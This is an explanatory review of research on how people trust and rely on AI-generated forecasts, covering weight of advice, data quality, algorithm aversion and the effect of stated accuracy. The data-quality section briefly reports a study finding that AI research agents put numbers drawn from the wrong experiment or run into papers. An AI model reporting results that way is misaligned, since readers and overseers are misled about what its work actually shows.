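# Human trust in AI-generated forecasts: how data quality and visual presentation shape stakeholder confidence

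## What trust in a forecast means and how it is measured

Software now forecasts rainfall, electricity demand, sales and the spread of disease, and many of these forecasts go to people who must decide how to act on them. Research on trust in forecasts studies how closely people follow a machine's predictions, what influences their decisions, and whether they follow good predictions more than bad ones. Much of this research builds on older work about how pilots and plant crews use automatic controls.

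Suppose an operator at a sewage works starts a night shift with rain on the way. Based on the radar and her experience, she expects 100 million litres to arrive by morning. The AI forecast is 140 million, charted with a shaded band from 115 to 170 million, and a yellow label shows that a flow gauge upstream has sent no reading for six hours. Emptying a storm tank would waste a night's pumping if the rain misses, but leaving it full would send sewage into the river if 140 million litres arrive. She raises her estimate slightly towards the forecast and plans for 110 million.

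### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A forecast is a statement about an outcome not yet known. It can be a single number, like the 140 million, a range, like the shaded band, or a probability. The band is a prediction interval if its makers meant it to contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. Everyday forecasts often mix these forms. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, begins with a hunter who hears of "a high of 40 with a chance of rain". The temperature is a single number, and the chance of rain is a probability with no number given.

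*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose by it. Most later work uses this definition. A person who trusts a forecast therefore expects it to serve their purpose, even though the outcome is uncertain and an error would harm them. Reliance is what the person does with the forecast, whether they follow it, adjust it or ignore it. The operator's 110 million shows how she relied on the forecast, but we can't infer from it how much she trusts the software.

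Lee and See place the two in a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. Similarly, the sewage operator might believe the 140 million completely and still leave the tank full because the pump is broken.

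Reliance without trust is just as common. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had a low opinion of AI's math but used it anyway. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Similarly, a planner whose company has dropped all other sources of forecasts has to use the AI forecast whether or not they trust it.

In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance itself, as long as the person is exposed to some risk. This definition is defensible in economics, where researchers mostly observe behaviour, but it means that "people trusted the forecast" can refer to a questionnaire answer in one paper and an action in another.

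A forecast's trustworthiness is how far it deserves trust, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Lee and See sort the evidence for trustworthiness into performance, process and purpose. The operator may know that the software did well last winter (performance) without knowing how it handles a gauge that stops reporting (process), or that its designers built it for annual budgets and not for a single night's pumping (purpose).

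### Calibrated trust and calibrated forecasts

Trust is calibrated when it matches the quality of the forecasts. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust. As an example of overtrust, they describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered. The corresponding errors in behaviour are over-reliance, which means following a forecast that should have been doubted, and under-reliance, which means rejecting one that should have been followed.

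Trust can also be about right on average but fail to match a system's performance in particular situations. Lee and See describe trust as having poor resolution when large differences in a system's capability produce only small differences in trust, and low specificity when people judge the whole system at once instead of its separate parts or its performance at different times. If an inflow forecast is excellent on dry days and poor in thunderstorms, an operator who trusts it moderately in all weather has both problems.

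A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a weather service is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which it gives a 70% chance of rain. A calibrated forecast is not necessarily useful, since a service that gave the long-run frequency of rain every day would be well calibrated but would not help anyone choose between Tuesday and Wednesday. Calibrated trust, by contrast, describes how people use a forecast. A demand planner shows it by following the machine's forecasts closely for milk, where its errors have been small, and loosely for umbrellas, where they have been large.

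*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports an experiment in which doctors' trust in an AI adviser did not track its reliability. Medical doctors diagnosed 30 cases, each first alone and then again after seeing advice from a simulated AI. For each case, the simulation drew a confidence between 50% and 95% and gave correct advice with exactly that probability, so its stated confidence was calibrated. The doctors' trust rose and fell even though this rule never changed. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Only 20 doctors took part in each condition, and a diagnosis concerns a present illness rather than a future event, but the mechanism does not seem specific to medicine.

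A person can also have calibrated trust in an overconfident forecast. For example, a buyer may have learned that forecasts a supplier calls "90% sure" come true about 70% of the time, and order accordingly.

### Asking people how much they trust

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) groups existing measures of trust into self-report, behavioural and physiological. Physiological measures, such as heart rate or brain activity, usually need special equipment. Most evidence about trust in forecasts comes from ratings and behaviour.

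On a rating scale, people agree or disagree with statements about the system or give a number. Srinivasan and Thomason asked for a score from 0 to 10 after every case, which lets researchers track changes in trust, whereas a questionnaire at the end of a session relies on memory. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* reports that many questionnaires also mix questions about attitude with questions about what people intend to do, which blurs the distinction that Lee and See drew.

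Trust ratings mostly fail to capture behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a standard trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the literature in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the correlation between trust and dependence across people was, on average, quite low. In experiments that changed the machine's reliability, they found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as actual use. A study that collects only ratings will therefore tend to exaggerate how much a better forecast changes what people do. However, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites some work in which ratings and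 behaviour agreed closely and other work in which they did not.

### Watching what people do

The simplest behavioural test asks people to choose whether their own forecast, another person's or the machine's will count, and often pays them for accuracy. Researchers have used such choices to study algorithm aversion, the preference for a human source over an equally good or better machine. A choice with money at stake is harder to fake than a rating, but it doesn't distinguish a slight preference for the machine from exclusive reliance on it. People may also choose the machine because they doubt their own forecasting ability.

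In other experiments, people give an answer, see the machine's answer, and can then revise their own. The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the machine's, including those that would have matched anyway. The switch rate, as Srinivasan and Thomason compute it, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the machine's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, object that neither rate shows whether the machine was right.

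A hypothetical example illustrates the objection. Two people each disagree with a machine on ten yes-or-no forecasts, of which the machine gets six right. Ana switches to the machine's answer on those six. Ben switches on two of them and on all four that the machine gets wrong. Both have a switch rate of 60%. Separating the cases by whether the machine was right shows that Ana has no over-reliance or under-reliance, while Ben accepts every wrong answer (over-reliance of 100%) and rejects four of the six right ones (under-reliance of 67%).

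This split is an improvement, but it suits forecasts less well than quiz questions. If a machine is right nine times in ten and users cannot tell beforehand which case it will get wrong, following it every time is sensible, yet the score counts following the wrong answer as over-reliance. That label is fair only if something visible at the time, such as a wide interval or a warning about the data, gave users a reason to doubt the forecast. Also, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, so their rates are weak evidence about plant operators.

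### Weight of advice

Many forecasts are quantities, and people can go part of the way towards a quantity. Weight of advice measures how far they go:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (machine forecast − first estimate)

The operator first estimated 100 million litres, the machine forecast 140 million, and her final figure was 110 million. She moved 10 million of the 40 million litres between her first estimate and the forecast, which gives a value of 10/40, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the person ignored the forecast, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Researchers have applied the measure to high-stakes forecasts. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians estimated the probability that patients with advanced cancer would survive two weeks, saw advice, and estimated again.

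The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the machine's, so researchers drop exactly those cases in which person and machine already agreed. When the two are close, a small change can produce an extreme weight. For example, with a first estimate of 100 and a forecast of 101, a final answer of 102 gives a weight of 2. Researchers usually set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* 0.67% of the values were undefined and 2.67% needed this adjustment, which is few enough to ignore. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* puts overshoots at about 6% of cases in the literature, and uses a version of the formula with absolute differences, which doesn't show whether a person moved towards the advice or away from it. If the operator had moved away from the forecast, down to 90, the formula above would give −0.25, while the absolute version would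 give 0.25, the same as for her actual move towards it.

The average weight a group gives to advice can hide how individuals used it. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three advice-taking studies and found that the weights clustered around three separate peaks in each, because some people choose either their own estimate or the advice outright, while others blend the two. A group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone gave the AI forecast and their own estimate equal weight, or that half the group ignored the forecast and half adopted it completely.

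A weight of zero is also ambiguous. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* raises the possibility that people use advice in some sense even when they give it no weight. For instance, a machine forecast close to a person's own may leave their estimate unchanged but make them more confident in it.

The figure also doesn't show why the operator gave the forecast that weight. Her 0.25 could come from doubt about the software, confidence in her own reading of the radar, or the yellow label. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* measured confidence and trust with separate questions. In its first study, 50 participants moved on average 24% of the way to the advice, and their confidence and trust had no significant correlation. Whether 0.25 was too little depends on how much weight the forecast deserved.

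Measuring trust in several ways can reveal effects that a measure of agreement alone would miss. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, and varied how finely the display marked the model's uncertainty. Marking uncertainty at each step of the reasoning did not change agreement with the model, but people became less confident in their own answers and did less checking elsewhere.

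### Data quality and three reasons for doubt

The yellow label on the operator's screen is a data-quality tag, which tells the user how reliable the data beside it are. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, define data quality as fitness for use and asked users what that involves. They first surveyed 137 people who worked or had worked with data, and collected 179 attributes. In a second survey, 355 business-school alumni rated the importance of 118 of these attributes, which were then grouped statistically into 20 dimensions. Thirty more people sorted the dimensions into piles, and 15 dimensions were kept, in four categories.

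| Category | Dimensions | A fault the sewage operator might meet |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Accuracy, objectivity, believability, reputation | A gauge reads 10% low |
| Contextual | Relevancy, timeliness, completeness, amount of data, added value | A gauge has been silent for six hours |
| Representational | Interpretability, ease of understanding, consistency, conciseness | Two gauges use different units and the screen shows neither |
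| Accessibility | Accessibility, access security | The night shift cannot open the maintenance log |

If data quality means fitness for use, it depends on the task. Readings that are six hours old are fine for an annual report but nearly worthless for planning tonight's pumping. Believability and reputation also count as parts of quality, which complicates research on trust. If a survey finds that people who rate the data highly trust the forecast more, the result is partly circular, because finding the data believable is part of rating them highly. Experiments avoid this problem by changing the data or what people learn about them.

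Traceability did not make the final 15 because the sorters could not agree where it belonged and the earlier raters had not ranked it highly. It looks more important now. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked numbers in papers written by AI research agents and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Only provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to them, reveals such errors.

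Bad data, chance and model error are three different reasons to doubt a forecast, and people easily confuse them. A gauge that stops reporting is a data fault, and it would spoil the forecast even if the model were excellent and the weather calm. Chance remains even with a perfect model and perfect gauges, which could still give only the odds that a storm will pass five kilometres to the north. Model error may arise because the model was trained on data from before a new housing estate was connected to the sewer.

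A single miss, such as 95 million litres arriving instead of 140, seldom shows whether chance, the model or a faulty gauge was to blame. It takes a run of forecasts to see whether the errors vary about as widely as the interval implied, recur in a certain kind of weather, or follow a particular gauge. The chart may not help much, because an interval computed from past errors will not widen when a gauge stops reporting unless someone designed it to. Each cause also calls for a different response. The operator can keep spare room in the tank to allow for chance, give the model less weight in thunderstorms if it fails in them, and send someone to read the level if a gauge is in doubt, although that reading will not make the storm itself any less uncertain.

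## Whether people prefer forecasts from machines or from people

If the sewage operator had heard the forecast of 140 million litres from an experienced colleague instead of the software, she might have moved more or less than a quarter of the way towards it. With the same storm, any difference would come from the source alone. Psychologists have tested this comparison in many experiments, some finding a preference for forecasts from people and others for forecasts from machines.

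Preferring human forecasters can lead to worse forecasts, because simple statistical formulas often forecast better than people do. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey cite a review of 136 studies on human health and behaviour in which formulas outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. They investigated why people reject such formulas, and suspected that seeing a machine make mistakes was part of the reason.

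### After people see the machine err

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments. In three, participants in a university laboratory acted as business-school admissions officers. They read eight facts about a real former student, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how the student had ranked among classmates on a mix of grades, reputation and later career. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts. In the other two, online participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers, as did a model.

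Four of the experiments varied what people saw before choosing. One group watched the model make forecasts and learned the true outcome each time. Another group made forecasts themselves and learned the outcomes, a third saw both records side by side, and a control group saw nothing. The series had 15 forecasts in the admissions task and 10 in the airline task. Everyone then chose either the model's forecasts or a human's to determine their pay, and could not mix the two. The human forecasts were usually the participant's own, but in the last experiment they were another participant's. In the first experiment, each of ten official forecasts earned $1 if it fell within five percentiles of the truth. In the airline task, the single official forecast earned $1 if it was perfect and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

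People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Of the 741 people who saw both the model's and a human's forecasting records, 610 (82%) saw the model outperform the human.

Even so, in all four experiments, people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. Judging from the published test statistics, seeing both records cut the share who chose the model by roughly 40 percentage points in the first admissions experiment and roughly 15 points in the larger airline experiment. Most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human instead. The drop was smallest in the airline task, where the model's advantage was largest. This suggests that accuracy had some influence on people's choices, although the two tasks also differed in pay and participants. Among people who had themselves seen the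 model outperform the human, the drop was statistically significant in three of the four experiments.

The better forecaster was hard to recognise in the admissions task. The model missed by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27, a difference that is easy to overlook in 15 noisy cases. The wrong choice also cost only 40 cents on average, since the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 and the participants' own $1.38. The difference should have been easier to see in the airline task, where people made about twice the model's error, but the wrong choice there cost only 17 to 20 cents on average.

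Participants also greatly overestimated how accurate the model and they themselves would be. In the larger airline experiment, the control group thought the model would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they would get 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had seen both records guessed 16 and 9, so they were more realistic but still expected the model to do much better. Yet even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not. Lower expectations therefore don't fully explain why people were less likely to choose the model after seeing it perform.

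Confidence ratings show a similar asymmetry. In the first experiment, people who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with about 2.6 among those who had. People's confidence in their own forecasts hardly depended on whether they had seen their own errors, which were larger than the model's. Most people who rated the two sources equally chose the human.

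### The same number under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave everyone identical advice but told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They then measured how far each person moved their own estimate toward the advice (the "weight of advice"). Both labels were true in the first three experiments, because the advice was an average of many people's estimates and averaging is a simple algorithm. Nobody learned how accurate the advice was before using it.

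| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight of advice, human label | Weight of advice, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Next chart position of ten songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much one person would like another on a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Participants gave the algorithm more weight in every row, even for romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues called this preference algorithm appreciation. When 119 researchers tried to predict the result for romantic attraction, they expected participants to give more weight to the advice labeled as human.

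Participants preferred the algorithm's advice but still relied on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, one group received advice from a single random person and the other from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. The first group moved their estimates 24% of the way toward the advice, and the second group moved theirs 34%. Averaging one's own guess with one other person's is a good rule, so the first group should have moved about 50% of the way. An average of 314 people's estimates deserves nearly all the weight, so the second group fell further short of the right amount than the first.

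The human advisers in these experiments were mostly anonymous members of the public, and participants might have relied more on an expert. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Önkal and others in which people gave human input more weight than statistical output when they adjusted forecasts. Advice from the operator's colleague, who has years of experience at the works, is closer to that human input than to a stranger's guesses about weights.

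### Professionals who discounted everything

Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals, the participants most like operators, with 301 online participants. Both groups estimated the weight of the person in the photograph and the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and Britain formally starting its exit from the EU before July 2017. The online participants relied more on advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, while the professionals relied little on advice of either kind.

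This hurt their accuracy. Logg and colleagues scored the three probability forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is

Brier score = (p − x)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − x))²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). With advice from people, the two groups were about equally accurate. With advice from an algorithm, the lay participants did better than the professionals.

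However, the experiment covered only three events, and the advice varied in accuracy. The advised probability was 20% for the Tesla event, and Tesla fell short (a score of 0.08). It was 54% for Britain's exit notice, which came (0.42), and only 12% for the sanctions, which arrived two days before the deadline (1.55). Copying the advice exactly would have produced an average score of 0.68, worse than the 0.50 from answering 50% every time. So the professionals did lose accuracy on these questions, but the experiment is weak evidence that ignoring algorithms makes professionals less accurate in general. The evidence is stronger that they were reluctant to take any advice, not just advice from machines.

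### Why the findings conflict less than their titles

Logg and colleagues reused the airline task from *Algorithm Aversion* and still found that most people preferred the algorithm, so the task can't explain the disagreement between the two sets of results. Their participants had not seen the algorithm's past performance. In the earlier experiments too, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were split about evenly. The results therefore agree where they cover the same situation, and the aversion appears once people have seen the algorithm make mistakes.

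Whether people compare the algorithm with themselves or with someone else also matters, though less. In the reused airline task, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups (3.8 and 3.7 out of 5), but participants were more confident in themselves (2.9) than in a stranger (2.5). Dietvorst and colleagues found the same tendency when they compared their experiments, and one of those experiments shows that self-confidence can affect the choice. When they paid people for landing within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5, participants became more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less, although the looser target also made the model's forecasts more likely to earn the payment. An operator may therefore be least willing to defer to the model on nights that look easy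 to forecast.

A preference for a human can come from a belief that people forecast better or from a plain dislike of taking answers from a machine. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates the two with a model. A person accepts an answer if its expected quality is at least as high as their distaste for its source. In the usual textbook form, expected quality is a weighted average:

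expected quality = (1 − w) × prior belief about the source + w × evidence about this answer

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the evidence becomes more precise. When evidence is thin, w is small, and the label strongly influences people's judgment through their prior belief. When evidence is precise, even a mistaken prior belief hardly matters, so any remaining effect of the label must come from distaste, which better evidence of accuracy can't remove.

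Antoniou tested the model by asking people to judge five answers to economics questions, labelled as written by human economists or AI chatbots. Participants did not systematically favour either source. This result is consistent with a population that has neither the belief nor the dislike, at least when the answers are not about the future and people have not seen the source fail.

The airline experiments look different. After seeing the records, people still believed the model was better, but they chose their own forecasts more often, as if watching the model err had made them dislike it. Another explanation, which Dietvorst and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that a five-point scale may miss some of the confidence that people lost. Both explanations concern a record of 10 or 15 forecasts, and someone who works with a system for months has far more evidence to learn from.

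### Which tasks people hand over

In research beyond these two papers, people's preference does depend on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposed that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment, and prefer humans if either condition fails. The studies covered 93 kinds of decision. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each kind for how capable people think AI is and how much the task calls for personalization. Its examples of tasks on which people tend to prefer AI include forecasting product sales.

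The results fit the proposal. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by an average of about a quarter of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Elsewhere, they preferred humans by an average of half a standard deviation (d = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37).

Rain, inflow and stock forecasts are impersonal, so for them the proposal depends only on perceived capability. The supplement to the meta-analysis reports impersonal tasks separately. When the researchers split the ratings at their medians, the effect for these tasks was 0.20 where AI seemed capable and −0.70 where it did not. When they kept the original split and dropped eight outlying results, the effects were 0.27 and −0.47. In *From Tools to Agents*, a second meta-analysis, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) also list capability among the characteristics that influence whether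 people accept AI. These findings are mildly encouraging for the idea that trust follows accuracy, as long as perceived capability bears some relation to actual capability.

Results varied widely between studies. In the median split, the 80% prediction interval for impersonal tasks where AI seemed capable ran from −0.26 to 0.66, so a new study of such a task could easily find a preference for humans. The ratings behind this split came from coders, not participants. Many of the studies concerned job interviews, restaurant robots or machine-written news, which have little to do with forecasting. The newest article in the analysis dates from 2022, and AI has become far more capable since then, so people may now think AI can do tasks that coders rated as beyond it.

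The meta-analysis also found stronger AI appreciation in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour, so people's opinions of AI may be more favourable than their behaviour towards it. Jackson Lu, one of the eight authors, does not claim that capability and personalization are the only factors that matter, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Another obvious candidate is the machine's record of errors, which drove the results in *Algorithm Aversion*.

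### Letting people change the forecast a little

If people reject a machine because they know it will sometimes be wrong and they can't correct it, letting them intervene should help. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In their first experiment, 288 people forecast how 20 high-school students had scored on a standardized maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They were told that they could use a model whose forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group could use the model only if they accepted its forecasts unchanged. A second could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could overrule 10 of the 20. A fourth saw all the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked.

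People were considerably more willing to use the model when they could change its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. A later experiment varied how much they could change the forecasts, but this made surprisingly little difference, so people seemed to want some control without caring much about the amount. People who could make changes were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts.

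The gain in accuracy comes from people who would otherwise have used no model at all. People's adjustments often make a good forecast worse, but a forecaster who worsens the model's forecast by up to 10 percentiles usually still ends up closer to the truth than one who forecasts without the model. Limiting the adjustments also limits how much worse they can make the forecast, and Dietvorst and colleagues found that, once people had received feedback, those with limited freedom to adjust performed better than those with full freedom.

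People may want to be able to correct any source they expect to make mistakes, whether it is a machine or a person. In a supplementary experiment, people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

Designers often hope that explaining a model will work as well as giving people control over its forecasts. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested explanation and control together. They asked 280 people to forecast hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time of day and the type of day. The model added up a separate contribution from each of these factors, so simple charts could show exactly how temperature or time of day changed the forecast. About half of the participants saw the charts. Separately, participants either could not change the model's forecasts, could shift them by up to 50 bicycles,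 or could use them freely. All participants knew that the model's forecasts were off by 80 bicycles on average.

Control again made people more likely to use the model. Of those who could shift the forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who could not change them. The group with full freedom was not given this choice. Transparency had little apparent effect. The model was chosen by 63.9% of people who had seen the charts and 60.2% of those who had not, and the charts did not noticeably strengthen or weaken the effect of control on accuracy. With 180 people making the choice, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 18, so a useful benefit from transparency remains possible. Participants saw the charts only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the charts described the model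 in general rather than the specific forecast. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that many people may not have worked through them.

Average errors were 128 bicycles for participants who could not change the model's forecasts, 110 for those who could make limited changes, and 100 for those who could change them freely. The model's average error was about 80, so most people would have done best to accept its forecasts unchanged. However, 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its forecasts, which suggests that some people could spot and correct its mistakes. Because the experiment used a single, fairly good model, it can't show whether the same freedom would have made people just as willing to use a bad one.

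### The label "AI" on a weather forecast

The public already relies on machines for weather forecasts. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, produces its forecasts with computer models based on the physics of the atmosphere. In 2026 it published a survey of over 6,000 UK adults that compared these forecasts with ones AI might generate in future. According to the Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*, around 80% would be confident making weather-related decisions with physics-based forecasts and around 40% with AI forecasts. About 78% thought the physics-based forecasts accurate, compared with about 45% for AI. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* reports that 11% were "very confident" in machine-learning weather prediction and 30% in established methods.

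AI and physics-based weather forecasts both come from software, so greater confidence in the physics-based ones cannot be a preference for people over machines. It looks more like a preference for the familiar. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports that around a fifth of respondents did not know how accurate AI forecasts would be, while less than 1% said this of physics-based ones. If we leave out the people who did not know, about 56% thought AI forecasts accurate, compared with about 79% for physics-based ones, and the gap shrinks from 33 points to 23. Edward Pope, who led the research, calls the public's attitude "rational scepticism", which seems fair, since respondents had decades of experience with physics-based forecasts and almost none with AI ones. Withholding confidence from an untested method is compatible with calibrated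 trust, even if the method later turns out to be excellent.

The survey can't show what people would do with an AI forecast, because it asked about a product that most of them had never knowingly used. Someone who says they lack confidence in AI may still bring in the washing when an app warns of rain, because checking takes more effort than believing it or because the app doesn't mention how it made the forecast. The Met Office doesn't yet run purely AI models in its operational forecasts, but machine learning has long been part of its forecasting process, so some people who doubt AI already act on forecasts it helped to produce. The Met Office's figures on action come from a separate survey after its red warning for extreme heat in June 2026. It found that 96% of people in the area knew of the warning and 97% of those said they had acted on it, but that warning came from the established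 system. To find out whether an AI label changes behaviour, researchers would have to issue the same warning under an AI label and a conventional one, and record who acts.

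## How stated and observed accuracy change trust

The more accurate a forecast is, the more weight it deserves, regardless of its label. When someone combines a machine's forecast with their own estimate, we can calculate the right weight with simple algebra and compare it with the weight they actually use.

### The weight a forecast deserves

Suppose that neither the person nor the machine runs too high or too low on average. Write σh for the person's typical error and σm for the machine's (strictly, the square root of the average squared error). The person gives the machine's forecast a weight of w and their own estimate a weight of 1 − w. If the two errors are independent, the blend has

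mean squared error = (1 − w)²σh² + w²σm²

This is smallest where its slope is zero, which means −2(1 − w)σh² + 2wσm² = 0. Solving for w gives

best w = σh² / (σh² + σm²)

If the sewage operator's typical error is 10 million litres and the software's is 5 million, the best weight on the software is 100/125, or 0.8, and the mean squared error is 0.04 × 100 + 0.64 × 25 = 20. Equal weights would give 31.25, which is worse than the 25 she would get by copying the software.

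The best weight to give the software's forecast depends only on the ratio of the operator's typical error to the software's. If her typical error is twice the software's, she should have raised her estimate from 100 million to 132 million, not 110 million. However, her screen also showed that a gauge had stopped reporting. If that fault triples the software's typical error from 5 to 15, the best weight falls to 0.31, and the 0.25 she gave it was about right.

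The errors are often not independent, because people and machines use much of the same evidence. If the radar misses a band of rain, the operator and the software will both forecast too little. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the best weight becomes

best w = (σh² − ρσhσm) / (σh² + σm² − 2ρσhσm)

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 makes the best weight on the software 75/75, or 1. The operator's estimate still contains information, but the software already uses that information better. She would improve the forecast more by phoning someone upstream than by studying the same radar again.

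People don't seem to adjust their weights this carefully. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites experiments by Balakrishnan and others in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insights were more valuable, and too little when those insights were less valuable. We would expect this if people blend their own judgment with the algorithm's output in similar proportions whatever the circumstances.

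*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated that people making forecasts gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from an enterprise AI and 0.55 to advice from a personal AI or a human expert. If the errors were independent, 0.65 would be the right weight for someone whose typical error was about 36% larger than the enterprise AI's. But the estimates are rough (the 95% confidence interval for the human expert runs from 0.37 to 0.71), and they depend on the method. Measured as weight of advice, reliance was only 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert.

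With a yes-or-no forecast, people can't partly adopt the advice; they must accept or reject it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models such decisions with two quantities: how well people can tell right advice from wrong, and how inclined they are to take advice at all. Being better at telling right from wrong advice always helps. The best inclination depends on whether the person or the machine is more accurate, and is neutral when they are equally accurate. The paper's alternative is to collect the human and machine judgments separately and combine them by a rule, so that nobody has to decide how far to trust the advice.

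### An advertised figure and twenty cases

An operator rarely knows σm, but she may have the developer's figure for it and remember how past forecasts turned out. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether the developer's figure still affects trust once people have seen the model perform.

In their first experiment, 1,994 online participants predicted whether each of 40 real speed daters wanted to see their date again. After each prediction, they saw the model's and could change their own. Some read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of other cases, and some read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same model predictions. After 20 cases, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

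Before that screen, people told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people told 60% or 70%, or given no figure. Stated accuracy mattered less afterwards, explaining about 6% of the variation in switching in the first half and about 1.4% in the second. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, models were advertised as 60% or 90% accurate and got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. After those cases, the advertised figure still affected trust in the models that had got all 20 right, but had no detectable effect for those that had got 55% right.

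In the third experiment, 1,042 people read that the model's accuracy was 50% or 90%, then saw it score 55%, 80% or 100%. Everyone got the same predictions in the second half, so any difference in how often they followed the model had to come from what they had read or seen earlier. People followed the model more if it had scored higher, whichever stated accuracy they had read. The stated accuracy also affected how often they followed it, even after a score of 55%, perhaps because 50% and 90% are further apart than the figures in the second experiment.

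So people responded to accuracy, but 20 cases are weak evidence of how accurate a model is. A model that is right 70% of the time has about a 24% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 cases right, which would make it look at least 80% accurate. The advertised figures in the first experiment came from tests on 500 other people, so they are statistically much more reliable than the score on the screen. The score is still worth looking at because, as Yin and colleagues point out, the cases a model is used on may differ from the ones its developers tested it on.

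A score of 11 out of 20 is stronger evidence. A model that was 90% accurate would score that low only about 6 times in 100,000, so people were right to stop believing the figure. A 60% model would get all 20 cases right only about 4 times in 100,000, yet people who had read 60% still followed a model with a perfect score less than people who had read 90%. People may be quicker to stop believing a stated accuracy that is too high than one that is too low, but the comparison is loose because the two groups judged different cases.

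Yin and colleagues also explored how each participant's trust changed between the two halves of the study. Trust tended to rise if the model had scored higher than the participant, except when the model had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. Comparing the model with oneself is sensible, because the best weight to give its predictions depends on both its errors and one's own.

### Accuracy overall and confidence in each prediction

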